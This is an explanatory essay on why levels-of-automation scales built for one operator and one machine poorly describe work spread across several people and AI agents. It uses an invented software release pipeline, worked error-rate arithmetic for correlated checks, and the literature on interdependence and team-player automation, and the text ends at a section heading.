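# Why single-operator automation scales fail to describe functions distributed across many people and AI agents

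## What an automation scale assumes, and what a distributed function adds

Automation is the use of a machine to carry out a function that a person used to carry out. Anyone who automates part of a job must decide which parts the machine does and which stay with people. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with equipment, call this problem function allocation. In 1951, the psychologist Paul Fitts gave an early answer by listing what people do better (detecting faint signals, improvising, exercising judgment) and what machines do better (responding quickly, applying great force smoothly, deducing). His list divided tasks into two categories. Levels of automation, which later became common, make finer distinctions. Each level is a rank on an ordered scale for how much of a task a machine does and how much a human does.

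Such scales are widely used. *Automation* (2003), a chapter in the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, lists levels of automation from high to low, and carmakers describe their vehicles using six levels defined by the engineering society SAE. These scales usually assume one person in charge of one machine. In some organizations, however, several people and several AI agents (AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps, using tools and acting on other systems) now pass a piece of work along, and some of the agents direct or check the others. Researchers disagree about whether a level on a scale can describe such an arrangement, and about what should supplement or replace the level if it can't.

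### Ten levels for an underwater arm

The best-known scale comes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, ranked ten ways in which a person and a computer could divide a decision. Most readers meet it in a condensed form that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens made famous in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. In outline it runs:

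| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human |
| 6 | Gives the human a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 5 | Acts on its own suggestion if the human approves |
| 4 | Suggests one course of action |
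| 3 | Narrows the choice to a few |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options |
| 1 | Offers no help: the human decides and acts |

Up to level 4, the computer only advises. At level 5 it acts with permission, and at level 6 it acts unless someone objects in time. Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the human is told afterwards.

The 188-page report from 1978 covers a narrow setting, the use of teleoperators to find, recover and handle objects under water. A teleoperator is a vehicle or arm, with sensors and motors, that a person controls from a distance. Divers were reaching their depth limits, and commercial divers in the North Sea were dying at an alarming rate. Remote arms were safer but clumsy, their cameras showed little in cloudy water, and delays and noise disturbed the link to the surface. Nobody could yet build a fully autonomous robot for such jobs. The compromise was supervisory control,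 in which a machine with its own computer acts alone for short periods under restricted conditions while a person monitors it from afar and sometimes steers it directly or reprograms it.

A program from the same laboratory used a mechanical arm to take a nut off a bolt. The operator moved the arm to the nut, pressed a button to record the position, set the force of the grip, recorded a half turn and added a short pull backwards. If the arm met more than a set resistance, the nut was still on the thread, so the arm went back, let go and turned again. If it met less, the nut was free and the program ended. The operator could take over at any time by pulling on the control stick. A ten-step scale of who decides and who acts is a sensible way to describe one person using one arm on one nut.

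The 1978 scale listed human functions and computer functions in separate columns, with arrows between them showing the flow of work. At level 5, the computer selects an action, the human approves it, and the computer carries it out. The 2000 version describes each level in one line of text, which shows how much is automated but not how work passes between the human and the computer.

Some of the wording also changed. In 1978, level 1 already included a computer, which carried out the decision after the human had done all the thinking and deciding. Level 6 gave the human plenty of time to stop the action, while the short form gives a restricted time. At level 10, the original computer could still choose to tell the human what it had done. These changes are small, and the missing arrows matter more. Arrows between two columns show two parties passing work to each other, and a diagram like that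 can be extended to more parties by adding columns.

### What the scale takes for granted

Every row of an automation scale assumes one human. That fits an operator at a console, and it matches how the field saw the job at the time. The US National Research Council's *Supervisory Control Systems* (1983) begins its definition of supervisory control jobs with an operator who has overall responsibility for controlling the system. An airliner doesn't fit this description, because the captain and the first officer divide the work by role, one as "pilot flying" and the other as "pilot not flying". Nobody could work out that division from the autopilot's level of automation.

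The scale also assumes a single computer that finds the options, selects among them, acts and reports. Later work on supervisory control allowed one command station to direct many robots, but each robot was still connected to that central station. When one program chooses an action and another carries it out, a phrase like "informs the human" becomes ambiguous, because the program that sends the report may have no record of why the other chose that action.

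An automation scale also assumes that there is one task and that human and computer are working toward the same result. De Winter, who studies automated driving at Delft University of Technology, draws on the 1978 report to distinguish sharing control, where human and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading it, where they take turns. Both arrangements rest on these assumptions, but neither is always true. At Nagoya in 1994, an airliner crashed after the first officer pushed the nose down to continue the approach while the autopilot, in its go-around mode, was commanding thrust and the horizontal stabilizer to climb away. The first officer and the autopilot were controlling the same aircraft toward opposite goals, and a rank from 1 to 10 cannot describe that conflict.

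Large systems also perform many tasks. Kaliardos (2022), writing from within the FAA, argues in *Enough Fluff* that "how is that aircraft automated?" has no simple answer, since an aircraft may have hundreds of functions and subfunctions, each with its own mix of human and machine. For cars, he counts three driving functions (speed, steering, and response to objects and events), each with a normal and a fallback mode, and each mode with or without a check that conditions are suitable. This gives 12 states, or 24 if deciding is separated from acting, compared with SAE's six levels. Kaliardos grants that the SAE scheme may suit its purpose of describing cars in general terms, but FAA specialists do not use such categories when the agency approves an aircraft design, because the categories hide details they need.

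The last assumption concerns time. Each level follows one action from the options to the report and stops there. A task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense, objected that a mission consists of changing functions, many of them running at once, and that each can be divided differently between human and computer at a given moment. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) quotes the task force with approval and adds that levels encourage people to see simultaneous activity as a sequence. A scale for single decisions also leaves out delayed effects, such as when someone approves an action with good reason on Tuesday and the damage appears on Thursday during somebody else's shift.

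Sheridan and Verplank do not deserve all the blame for this. In his later book, *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan explains that they proposed the levels to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and that they never intended the paper as guidance for design. Canellas and Haga (2020) report the same disclaimer from him, and in 2000 he remarked that people had taken the published descriptions more seriously than expected. When Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan listed ten challenges for people who supervise automated systems in networked warfare, they listed the appropriate level of automation separately from decision-making through team coordination, which suggests that Sheridan did not expect a level to cover the work of a team.

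For distributed work, the objection to the scale is mostly an objection to applying it beyond the single operator it assumes.

### One software change, eight parties

A distributed function is a piece of an organization's work whose result depends on several people and machines, none of which does or sees all of it. Describing one requires choosing a unit of analysis, which can be one operator with one machine, a team, or a whole organization. The ten levels assume that the unit is one operator with one machine.

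At an invented software company, a product manager requests a feature that lets customers download their invoices. A planning agent splits the request among three coding agents, which write the code. A reviewing agent checks the result and either returns it or passes it to a release engineer, who decides whether it goes live. If the feature fails at two in the morning, the on-call engineer has to repair it, though she did not request, write, check or release it.

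A handoff is a transfer of work, and of responsibility for it, from one person, team or machine to another. The planning agent and the reviewing agent are supervising agents, meaning AI agents that assign, check or stop the work of other AI agents.

Eight parties form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs. Three of the parties are human and five are agents, so 3 × 5 = 15 of the pairs join a human and a machine. Another 3 join two humans, such as the release engineer and the on-call engineer. The remaining 10 join two agents, such as the planning agent and a coding agent. Sheridan and Verplank wrote their scale for human-machine pairs, and it does not cover the other 13.

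Counting pairs is crude, because some pairs, such as the product manager and the night engineer, may never communicate. But most of the work in this company passes between pairs outside the scale. If the reviewing agent sends nothing back, the invoice feature goes through nine handoffs: one from the product manager to the planning agent, three to the coding agents, three more to the reviewing agent, one to the release engineer and one to the on-call engineer. Only two of the nine are between a human and a machine. Some pairs matter even without a handoff, since two coding agents that edit the same file can break each other's work.

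Adding agents further increases the share of pairs that are between agents. If the company ran eight coding agents instead of three, it would have 30 human-agent pairs and 45 pairs of agents. The number of human-agent pairs grows in proportion to the number of agents, while the number of agent pairs grows roughly with its square.

The scale can still rate each of the 15 pairs separately. If the reviewing agent deploys the code as soon as the release engineer approves, that pair is at level 5. If the coding agents keep logs that the on-call engineer sees only when she asks for them, she is at level 8 with each of them. But the company can't combine these levels into one figure for the whole function, because they are ranks, and the average of a 5 and an 8 has no clear meaning. Bradshaw and colleagues doubt even the ranking, since it is not always clear which of two actions belongs higher.

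The pairs also affect each other. Suppose the planning agent assumes that every customer has a single billing address, and the coding agents build on that. The reviewing agent tests the code against the plan and finds no fault. The release engineer reads a summary of the review and approves. Her approval is still rated level 5, but she has approved an assumption that she never saw and that arose between two agents. The level describes her formal power to refuse, but not whether she had any grounds to use it. It also doesn't establish who is responsible for the wrong invoices. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists this problem among the criticisms that David Kaber, a human factors researcher, collected in his 2018 paper on levels.

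### Six positions

There are at least six views on what a description of a function distributed across people and AI agents should contain. Defenders of the scales would keep them and rate each stage of the work separately. Bradshaw and colleagues start from interdependence, what people and machines need from each other, because in their view good teamwork takes more than a good division of tasks. Researchers who study work groups treat the whole crew and its instruments as one unit and trace how knowledge moves through it. Others study how cost and workload push an organization's everyday practice toward its safety limits over months or years. Engineers who map control structures show who commands whom, what feedback returns, and each controller's model of what it controls. The last group cares most about responsibility and requires that the system's behaviour be traceable to at least one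 person who understands both the system and their own part in it.

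## The case for keeping scales: rating each stage of the work separately

Researchers who want to keep levels of automation respond to the complaint that one number can't describe a whole job by using several numbers. This approach comes from the 2000 paper that made the ten levels famous, in which Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens divided a function into four stages and gave each stage its own level. The resulting profile addresses much of the criticism of the scales, but it works less well when the parts of a function affect each other.

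### Four stages, each with its own level

The stages roughly follow a psychological model of how people handle information, in which a person senses something, interprets it, chooses a response and carries it out.

Information acquisition means gathering data. At a low level of automation, a machine only moves the sensors, as when a radar sweeps the sky, and a person looks at all the results. At a middle level, the machine also sorts the data, for instance by listing aircraft in order of urgency. At a high level, it filters the data and shows the person only what passes. Information analysis means drawing conclusions from the data. A simple version projects an aircraft's present course a few minutes ahead, and a more advanced one merges many readings into a single value. Decision selection means choosing among possible actions, and the ten-level scale applies mainly to this stage. Action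 implementation means carrying out the choice. The 2000 paper gives the example of a photocopier, whose user can sort the pages by hand or have the machine sort, collate and staple them.

Two aircraft systems show why rating each stage separately is more informative than giving a single rank. The collision avoidance system in most airliners tracks nearby traffic, works out which aircraft is a threat and tells the pilot to climb or descend, but the pilot flies the manoeuvre. Some US fighter aircraft have a system that detects an imminent crash into the ground and takes over the controls. Both systems highly automate gathering and analysing information, but they differ in how much of the decision they automate. The fighter system has saved several lives, according to the National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), though it may also make pilots complacent.

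The 2000 paper includes a procedure for choosing the levels. A designer picks a provisional level for each stage and considers whether the person would still have a manageable workload and understand the situation, and whether they would become complacent, stop checking the machine or lose their skills. The designer then considers how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong decision or action would be, revises the levels and repeats the evaluation. For air traffic control, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens favoured high levels for gathering and analysing information, provided that the equipment is reliable. For risky decisions, they wanted the computer to do no more than suggest a preferred option.

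They also acknowledged that the four stages simplify how people think, and that in most tasks the stages depend on each other and overlap in time. A controller who is still gathering data has usually begun to form a plan, and the plan affects what she looks at next. The model gives designers a list of choices and some questions to ask about each, but it does not prescribe what to automate.

A year earlier, Mica Endsley and David Kaber had published a similar scheme in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). They divided control work into monitoring, generating options, selecting an option and implementing it, and they assigned each function to the human, the computer or both. Thirty people then worked under various levels in a simulation that included several automation failures. The taxonomy has ten levels:

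| Level | Monitoring | Generating options | Selecting | Implementing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
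| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

These levels correspond to recognizable ways of working. For example, "batch processing" resembles the speed, heading and altitude modes of the MD-11 airliner's autopilot, in which the pilot chooses a value and the autopilot holds it.

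Four functions with three possible assignments each give 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 combinations, of which the taxonomy keeps ten. The order of the ten is also less natural than their numbering implies. Between levels 6 and 7, the computer takes over generating options, while selecting among them goes back to the human alone. Whether level 7 is "more automated" than level 6 depends on which of the two functions matters more. A reader can see this trade in the row of assignments but not from the level number alone, which favours keeping the columns and makes the number look less important.

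### How Kaber, Endsley and Wickens defend levels

In 2018 the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* devoted a special issue to the dispute, with a lead article by Kaber and replies from other specialists. Kaber conceded a good deal, including that experiments on levels had given inconsistent results. According to Jamieson and Skraaning's *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, he still wanted to keep levels because they are "handy" and because researchers have nothing better to give designers yet. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have spent twenty years on simulator studies of complex process control, answer that the lack of a replacement is a poor reason to keep a faulty concept. They are right, but defenders of levels have better arguments than this one.

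Their best argument is that a level makes a designer state who decides. The National Academies' committee, which Endsley chaired, summarizes her reply and Kaber's to the critics, starting with the point that levels give "semi-autonomous" a formal meaning. The word needs one because it can describe very different arrangements. Suppose the software company from the earlier example calls its release process semi-autonomous, and a change is ready while the release engineer is asleep. At level 5, nothing happens until she wakes up and approves it. At level 6, the change goes live when her time to object runs out. At level 7, it goes live at once and she reads about it when she wakes up. The company has to choose one of these arrangements, and a team that never discusses levels will still have chosen one, perhaps without noticing.

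A second argument is that levels let researchers compare systems and connect them with evidence about people. If two systems share a level at a given stage, researchers can ask whether their operators lose track of the situation in the same way. Wickens combines stages and levels into one measure, the degree of automation, which rises when a system automates later stages or reaches a higher level within a stage. He expects more automation to help in routine work and hurt when the automation fails, though researchers dispute whether experiments bear this out in complex workplaces. In *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After*, Wickens (2017) argues that simplifying some parts of the model and elaborating others can partly address Kaber's concern about using it in design.

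One system is clearly more automated than another if it rates higher at some stages and lower at none. But one release tool might filter the information heavily and leave the decision to an engineer, while another shows the engineer everything and then deploys by itself. To rank these two, someone has to decide how much weight to give automated filtering relative to automated decisions.

Different scales also use the same number for different arrangements. At level 4 of the ten-level scale from 1978, the computer suggests one course of action and waits. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) uses an eight-level scale adapted from NASA. At level 4 of that scale, the human picks a task from the computer's proposals, but the computer goes ahead with its own proposal if the human doesn't choose in time. That would be close to level 6 on the 1978 scale.

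Endsley and Kaber can also answer the criticism that levels are static, because a level can change over time. Researchers distinguish adaptive automation, in which the system sets the level, from adaptable automation, in which the operator does. The software company might let the reviewing agent release small changes on its own during the day and require approval at night, when fewer people are around to repair the damage. The National Academies cite a 2004 experiment by Kaber and Endsley in which the level mainly affected people's awareness of the situation, while the time they spent under automatic control mainly affected their workload. A designer who wants to control both effects has to plan a schedule of levels, which makes the description longer but still expresses it in levels.

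The last argument matters most for distributed functions, because a large function consists of smaller ones, and a designer can rate each of them, stage by stage, without assigning a level to the whole. By this argument, Kaliardos's complaint that an aircraft has hundreds of functions means only that the designer has more functions to rate.

Van Tuijn and colleagues, at the Dutch research organization TNO, tried this in a small study of a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. They first showed two experts in naval operations interfaces for two designs, one at level 4 throughout and the other at level 6, in a three-step scenario that went from low urgency to an acute threat. Neither design was better in every situation. The team then built a mixed version in which software gathers and interprets sensor data at level 6, ranks possible actions at level 4, and carries out routine manoeuvres by itself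 but gives the human a say before anything dangerous or escalatory. Two more experts reviewed it, and the reviews supported using different levels for different stages.

The views of four experts who looked at interface designs are weak evidence that a mixed design works at sea. Van Tuijn and colleagues also list drawbacks: operators may lose track of who is in control, and heavy automation in the early stages may lead them to trust the system too much and step in too late. Still, rating each stage separately gave the designers and naval experts something specific to disagree about. A vaguer description might have hidden a detail of the team's rule for dangerous actions, which lets the software act either after the human approves or once a visible countdown runs out. The team calls both "human-approved execution", although in the second case the human may have done nothing.

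People who build and operate complex systems have mixed experience with levels. Jamieson and Skraaning report that several airlines trained their pilots with a simple hierarchy of automation levels and later gave it up, because pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other features on and off independently, in combinations that don't fit a hierarchy. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a software architect from the oilfield services company Schlumberger asked whether anyone found levels useful, and nobody said yes. The airlines' experience is evidence against using one hierarchy for the whole flight deck, but it provides little evidence about rating each feature separately. Jamieson and Skraaning object to separate ratings for a different reason. They argue that as designers add hierarchies for different stages, functions and circumstances, they come closer to describing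 one unique case and can learn less from it about the next.

### The software change, party by party

The table below matches the eight parties in the company that builds the invoice feature with the four stages. The last column gives the level of each decision as seen by the people in the company. The agents' decisions are at level 8 because the agents keep logs that a person can read on request.

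| Party | Gathers | Analyses | Decides | Acts | Level of the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product manager | Customers' requests | What customers need | Which feature to ask for | Writes the request | 1 |
| Planning agent | The request and the existing code | Which parts have to change | How to split the work, and what to assume about customers | Assigns the parts | 8 |
| Three coding agents | Their shares of the plan | How the existing code behaves | How to write each part | Write the code | 8 |
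| Reviewing agent | The new code and the plan | Whether the code fits the plan | Whether to return the code or pass it on | Returns it, or writes a summary for the release engineer | 8 |
| Release engineer | The summary | How risky the change looks | Whether to approve | Gives the approval; the reviewing agent deploys | 5 |
| On-call engineer | Alerts and logs | What went wrong | How to repair it | Makes the repair | 1 |

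In the decision column, five agents make every choice between the product manager's request and the release engineer's approval, and people find out about those choices only if they ask. The mistaken assumption that each customer has a single billing address arose here, in the planning agent's row. The separate ratings also make it possible to see a simple remedy that a single level for the whole function would have hidden. The product manager, who knows the customers, could approve the plan before anyone writes code, which would move the planning decision from level 8 to level 5.

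The release engineer's profile across the four stages is more worrying than her cautious-sounding level 5. She gets her information from a summary, so a machine has already filtered it, and the same machine has done most of the analysis. A designer who fills in the table honestly will see that she has very little information to decide with. The complaint that her level describes her formal power to refuse, and not her grounds for using it, is therefore weaker against the four-stage model than against the ten levels alone.

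The table leaves some things out. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, recounts that Neelam Naikar, another contributor to the 2018 issue, distinguishes who does a piece of work from who can do it. A company where the on-call engineer can approve releases when the release engineer is ill would have the same table as a company where nobody can, but it would cope much better with the absence. "Informs the human only if asked" also doesn't specify which human when there are three. The product manager is most likely to spot the billing mistake, but she may not know that the planning agent keeps a log.

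A designer could fix these omissions by adding a column or a footnote, but combining the rows into a statement about the whole function is harder.

### Two checks that miss the same faults

Suppose 10% of the company's changes are faulty. The reviewing agent and the release engineer both check changes before they reach customers. Each misses 20% of the faults, and either can stop a change. Out of 1,000 changes, 100 are faulty, and 20 of those get past the reviewing agent.

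If the release engineer's check is independent of the agent's, she misses 20% of the 20 faulty changes that reach her, and 4 go live. If she reads only the reviewing agent's summary, she cannot find what the agent overlooked, and all 20 go live, five times as many.

A defender of the four-stage model can fairly object that the profile does register this difference, because an engineer who reads the code herself gathers her own information, which lowers her level of automation at that stage. A stricter example meets this objection. Suppose the engineer reads a machine-written summary in both companies. In the first, a separate testing program writes it from the product manager's original request, without seeing the plan or the review. In the second, the reviewing agent writes it. Both companies now have the same level at every stage, since software gathers and analyses the engineer's information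 to the same degree, she approves at level 5, and software deploys the change. If the testing program's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewing agent's, the first company still lets 4 faulty changes through and the second lets through 20.

Testing each check separately wouldn't expose the problem. Give the 100 faulty changes to an engineer who repeats the reviewing agent's verdict, and she catches 80 and misses 20, exactly as an independent engineer would. The engineers differ only in which 20 they miss. In symbols, if *f* is the share of changes that are faulty, *m* is the share of faults that the agent misses, and *c* is the chance that the engineer misses a fault *given that the agent has missed it*, then the share of all changes that go live with a fault is

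*f* × *m* × *c*.

With independent checks, *c* is 0.2 and the product is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.004. With a shared summary, *c* is 1 and the product is 0.02.

The two checks' misses can also be partly correlated. Let *r* be their correlation, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. For these error rates, 4 + 16*r* faulty changes go live per 1,000, so a correlation of one half gives 12. The number can also fall below 4 if the engineer concentrates on the kinds of fault that the agent handles badly. In the best case, the engineer catches everything the agent misses and no faulty change goes live, even though each check still misses 20% of the faults on its own. The same levels and individual error rates can therefore result in anywhere from 0 to 20 faulty changes going live per 1,000.

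Extra checks can make the description even more misleading. If the company adds a third independent check with the same error rate, the expected number of faulty releases falls from 4 to 0.8 per 1,000. If the third checker reads the same summary as the release engineer, the number stays at 20. In a table of parties and stages, a company with three people and agents reading one another's conclusions looks better protected than a company with two independent checks, even though it lets through five times as many faulty releases.

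A plan can create dependence just as a summary can. Suppose the separate testing program worked from the planning agent's plan instead of the original request. It would share the reviewing agent's assumption about billing addresses, and both would pass the faulty invoices, even though neither saw the other's results.

### What is left of a level once dependence is added

Defenders of levels reply that a designer can set the levels first and then account for how people and machines depend on one another. Kaber proposed such a sequence in a 2019 review of the special issue. In the concept phase, designers use the original taxonomy of levels to sketch which functions people and machines could perform. During detailed design, they use coactive design, a method by Matthew Johnson and colleagues for working out how people and machines must coordinate, and John Lee's network analysis, which maps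 the connections among agents and their competition for resources. In development and testing, they check the interdependence again on prototypes. Endsley similarly included the level of automation in a broader model of how people oversee autonomous systems, alongside other variables such as interface design.

This reply answers the charge that a defender of levels must ignore dependence. Network analysis could show that the release engineer and the reviewing agent rely on the same source, and the company could fix that before the first release. But the correction comes entirely from the added method. The formula for faulty releases does not include levels, and someone who knew every level in the company but not *c* could not calculate the result. The National Academies' committee sided with the defenders but seems to have recognized this gap. It listed methods for managing several AI systems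 at different levels as an unsolved research problem, and it asked researchers to study the dependencies among such systems and the behaviour that emerges from them.

Levels still have an effect. Suppose the same company moves the release step from level 5 to level 6, and the release engineer can look at only half of the changes before her time to object runs out. If her check is independent, 10 of the 20 faulty changes that reach her go live unexamined and she misses 2 of the other 10, so 12 go live in total. If she only repeats the reviewing agent's verdict, looking at the changes makes no difference.

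| Faulty changes that go live, per 1,000 | Independent check | Check that repeats the agent's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Level 5: waits for approval | 4 | 20 |
| Level 6: goes live unless she objects, and she looks at half | 12 | 20 |

Moving from level 6 to level 5 prevents 8 faulty releases in one company and none in the other. A manager who wants more human control and asks for approval on every change might therefore gain a lot from the engineer's time or nothing. The level matters, but how much depends on something the rating doesn't include.

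The levels still provide a useful record of authority. For every decision in a distributed function, a level shows whether a machine must wait for a person, may proceed unless someone stops it, or may act without asking. A company can use this record to find decisions that no person attends to and to settle arguments about what "semi-autonomous" meant. The record doesn't need to be a scale, though. Van Tuijn and colleagues gave each of their eight levels a name, such as "task delegation" or "goal delegation", because a number alone can hide what a level means. The software company could label the release step "waits for approval" instead of rating it 5.

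Jamieson and Skraaning ran into the limits of such a record when they worked on concepts for highly automated nuclear plants. They had to decide whether operators should deal with many automated agents or with one that represents the rest, and whether one crew member should handle that exchange or the whole crew should be able to follow it. They found no useful guidance in the research on levels of automation. Each action in the plant could have the same level of automation whichever arrangement they chose.

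## The case for interdependence: designing what people and machines need from each other

Whether a nuclear plant has many automated agents or one that represents the rest greatly affects what its operators have to know and whom they have to ask. Some researchers think designers should start from these needs. They call the relation interdependence, meaning that one party needs, or can benefit from, what another does or knows. Their theory comes from the study of conversation. A group at the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) and its partners later turned it into a design method with tables and colour ratings.

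### What a convoy of two cars needs

The psychologist Herbert Clark observed how much two people in conversation have to coordinate. Each has to follow what the other is saying while preparing a reply, and they have to settle whose turn it is without discussing it. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) extended his account to relay races, highway traffic and football coaching. It calls an activity joint if the parties intend to work together and what each does depends on what the others do. By this definition, two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not engaged in joint activity, and neither are two researchers who work in parallel on separate halves of a paper and then put them together.

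One of their examples is a convoy. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going somewhere near his home, so he can follow her. This works only if she knows he is behind her, because she has to drive more slowly and avoid shortcuts that are hard to follow. Suppose a friend tells Alice that Bob will follow, but Bob never hears whether she agreed. When she turns down several side streets, he may decide she is lost and drive off, and she may then circle back to look for him. If he takes one wrong turn, she may decide he now knows the way and leave him.

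Bob and Alice lack what Klein and colleagues call a Basic Compact, a usually unspoken agreement to coordinate, put some short-term goals aside, repair misunderstandings and tell the others before dropping out. The convoy shows how hard it is to arrange such an agreement through a third party. The software company from the earlier sections also does most of its work through a third party, since the product manager reaches the coding agents only through the planning agent. If a coding agent drops an awkward part of the request, it reports to a planning agent that may not know why that part mattered.

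Coordination also requires that the parties can predict and redirect each other, and that they have common ground, which is the relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions they share. Clark adds, in the chapter *Common ground* of his 1996 book *Using Language*, that people can act jointly only on the information they think the others share. In a relay race, a runner can shout "stick" and the next runner puts a hand back for the baton. Klein and colleagues also describe an anaesthesiologist who returned to an operating room and remarked that the patient's heart was beating fast. The resident replied that this was better than slow. From that answer, the anaesthesiologist could work out that the heart rate had first dropped and that the treatment had overshot.

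People who work together have to maintain their common ground. *Grounding in communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) describes how people check that others have understood them, and how the checking differs between a casual chat and a call to directory assistance. Klein and colleagues divide common ground into what the parties know beforehand, what has happened so far and the current state of the work. When an alert wakes the company's on-call engineer at two in the morning, she has the background knowledge but knows very little about what has happened or the current state of the work. According to *Designing like a joint cognitive system* (2021), a Surfing Complexity blog post on software work, software engineers' most popular example of common ground is the improvised team that responds to an incident.

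Some researchers in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW) doubt Clark's theory. Timothy Koschmann argues that it doesn't adequately explain how meaning emerges step by step between people, and he questions its use for studying awareness at a worksite. *Reconsidering Clark's Theory in CSCW* replies that most criticisms concern the parts about spoken conversation, and that the broader model of joint action is still useful. A designer can leave much of this dispute open, because deciding what the on-call engineer must be told doesn't require a theory of how she comes to understand it.

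### Ten demands on a machine that works in a team

In 2002 Christoffersen and Woods named two basic features of an automated team player in *How to make automated systems team players*. Users must be able to see what it is doing and will do next, and they must be able to redirect it easily. Two years later, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004), in *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, drew up a longer list. In condensed form, an agent that works in a team has to:

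1. keep to a Basic Compact, which includes giving notice when it can't do its part
2. model what the others intend and how the work is going
3. be predictable, and predict the others
4. accept direction
5. make its status and intentions obvious
6. interpret the others' signals
7. negotiate goals when the situation changes
8. treat plans as provisional and revise them with the others
9. help direct attention to what matters
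10. help keep down the cost of coordination

Some of these demands conflict. An agent that adapts to its operator's working style becomes harder to predict, so the operator may become less willing to adapt in return. Reporting every step makes an agent's status obvious, but it gives people too many messages to read and makes coordination take more effort.

Aircraft icing shows how difficult the ninth demand is. When ice on a wing makes the lift uneven, the automation can compensate without telling the crew. The crew may notice nothing until the automation nears the limit of what it can correct, and then have to take over an aircraft they are not prepared to handle. *Ten Challenges* objects to the usual remedy, an alarm at a fixed threshold, because such alarms typically go off too early, and therefore too often, or too late.

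The same article describes an army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander couldn't tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check. The display made the event available to everyone but didn't show who had seen it. The coding agents' logs have the same flaw. The on-call engineer can read them on request, but nothing shows the agent whether anyone has read an entry.

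In 2004, Klein, Woods and colleagues thought that no automation existing or in prospect could fully enter into a Basic Compact. They expected that future agents might take part as a young child or a novice does, understanding things literally and having little sense of what others need. AI agents that read and write ordinary language can now easily produce some of the signals, such as acknowledging an instruction or explaining a choice. But a fluent acknowledgement doesn't guarantee that the agent will do what it promised, so people still have to compare its reports with its actions.

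### Able to act alone, allowed to act alone

*The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the Defense Science Board report mentioned in the first section, advised the US Department of Defense to abandon the debate over how to define levels of autonomy. According to Bradshaw and colleagues, who quote the report at length, its task force of retired officers, technologists and academics unanimously found the definitions irrelevant to the department's real problems. Organizations had turned descriptions from the 1970s into development roadmaps, as though each level were a harder stage on the way to full autonomy. The task force thought the debate had wasted time and money. It also objected to treating autonomy as a "widget", a component to add to a vehicle, rather than as a capability of the larger system of people and machines.

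Bradshaw and colleagues built their seven myths on that report. The myth that matters most for scales is that autonomy is a single thing. They separate self-sufficiency, which is how well a machine can manage without help, from self-directedness, which is how free it is from outside control. NASA's early Mars rovers could do more by themselves than NASA let them do. Mistakes would have been costly, so a large team of engineers directed the rovers closely. The two properties combine in four ways:

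| | Low self-sufficiency | High self-sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| **High self-directedness** | Over-trust: the machine acts freely in situations it can't handle | People may not understand what the machine is doing |
| **Low self-directedness** | Burden: people have to do or direct most of the work | Under-reliance: the machine's abilities go unused |

In the upper right cell, the machine is both capable and free to act, but the arrangement can still fail. For example, a reviewing agent that handles most changes well and releases them itself may leave the engineers unable to follow its reasons when it goes wrong.

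An automation level mainly records self-directedness. Two release tools that deploy immediately and then inform the engineer are both at level 7, even if one catches most faults and the other catches few. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) shows how confusing a single rank can be. It describes a machine at level 6 that finds options, selects one and acts, but only when a person asks. The machine is ranked as semi-autonomous, although it is fully self-sufficient, because it can do every part of the task, and has no self-directedness, because it never starts the task itself.

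They also question the low ranks. A computer that narrows the choice to a few options is only at level 3, but if the person has no other way to learn what the options were, the computer has strongly influenced the decision. The release engineer is in this position when she approves a change based on the reviewing agent's summary.

The second myth is that levels are a sound basis for roadmaps, and the third is that autonomy is a widget. The last four are that autonomous systems are autonomous, that full autonomy ends the need for collaboration, that machines simply substitute for people or multiply their abilities, and that full autonomy is possible and always desirable. Bradshaw and colleagues counter the fourth myth with the example of a Navy SEAL, who looks highly autonomous but relies on his team, which relies on the rest of the Navy. They also dispute the idea of substitution, arguing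 that a machine that takes over a task changes the task and leaves people with new work, such as setting the machine's goals and monitoring it.

The careful defenders of levels believe few of these myths. Endsley and Kaber never claimed that full autonomy is always desirable, and a four-stage profile already has more than one dimension. The essay is most convincing against officials and manufacturers who treat a higher level as progress. But its argument about substitution also applies to the defenders, because if automating one step creates new dependencies elsewhere, a designer can't safely choose a level for each step separately.

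### Coactive design, step by step

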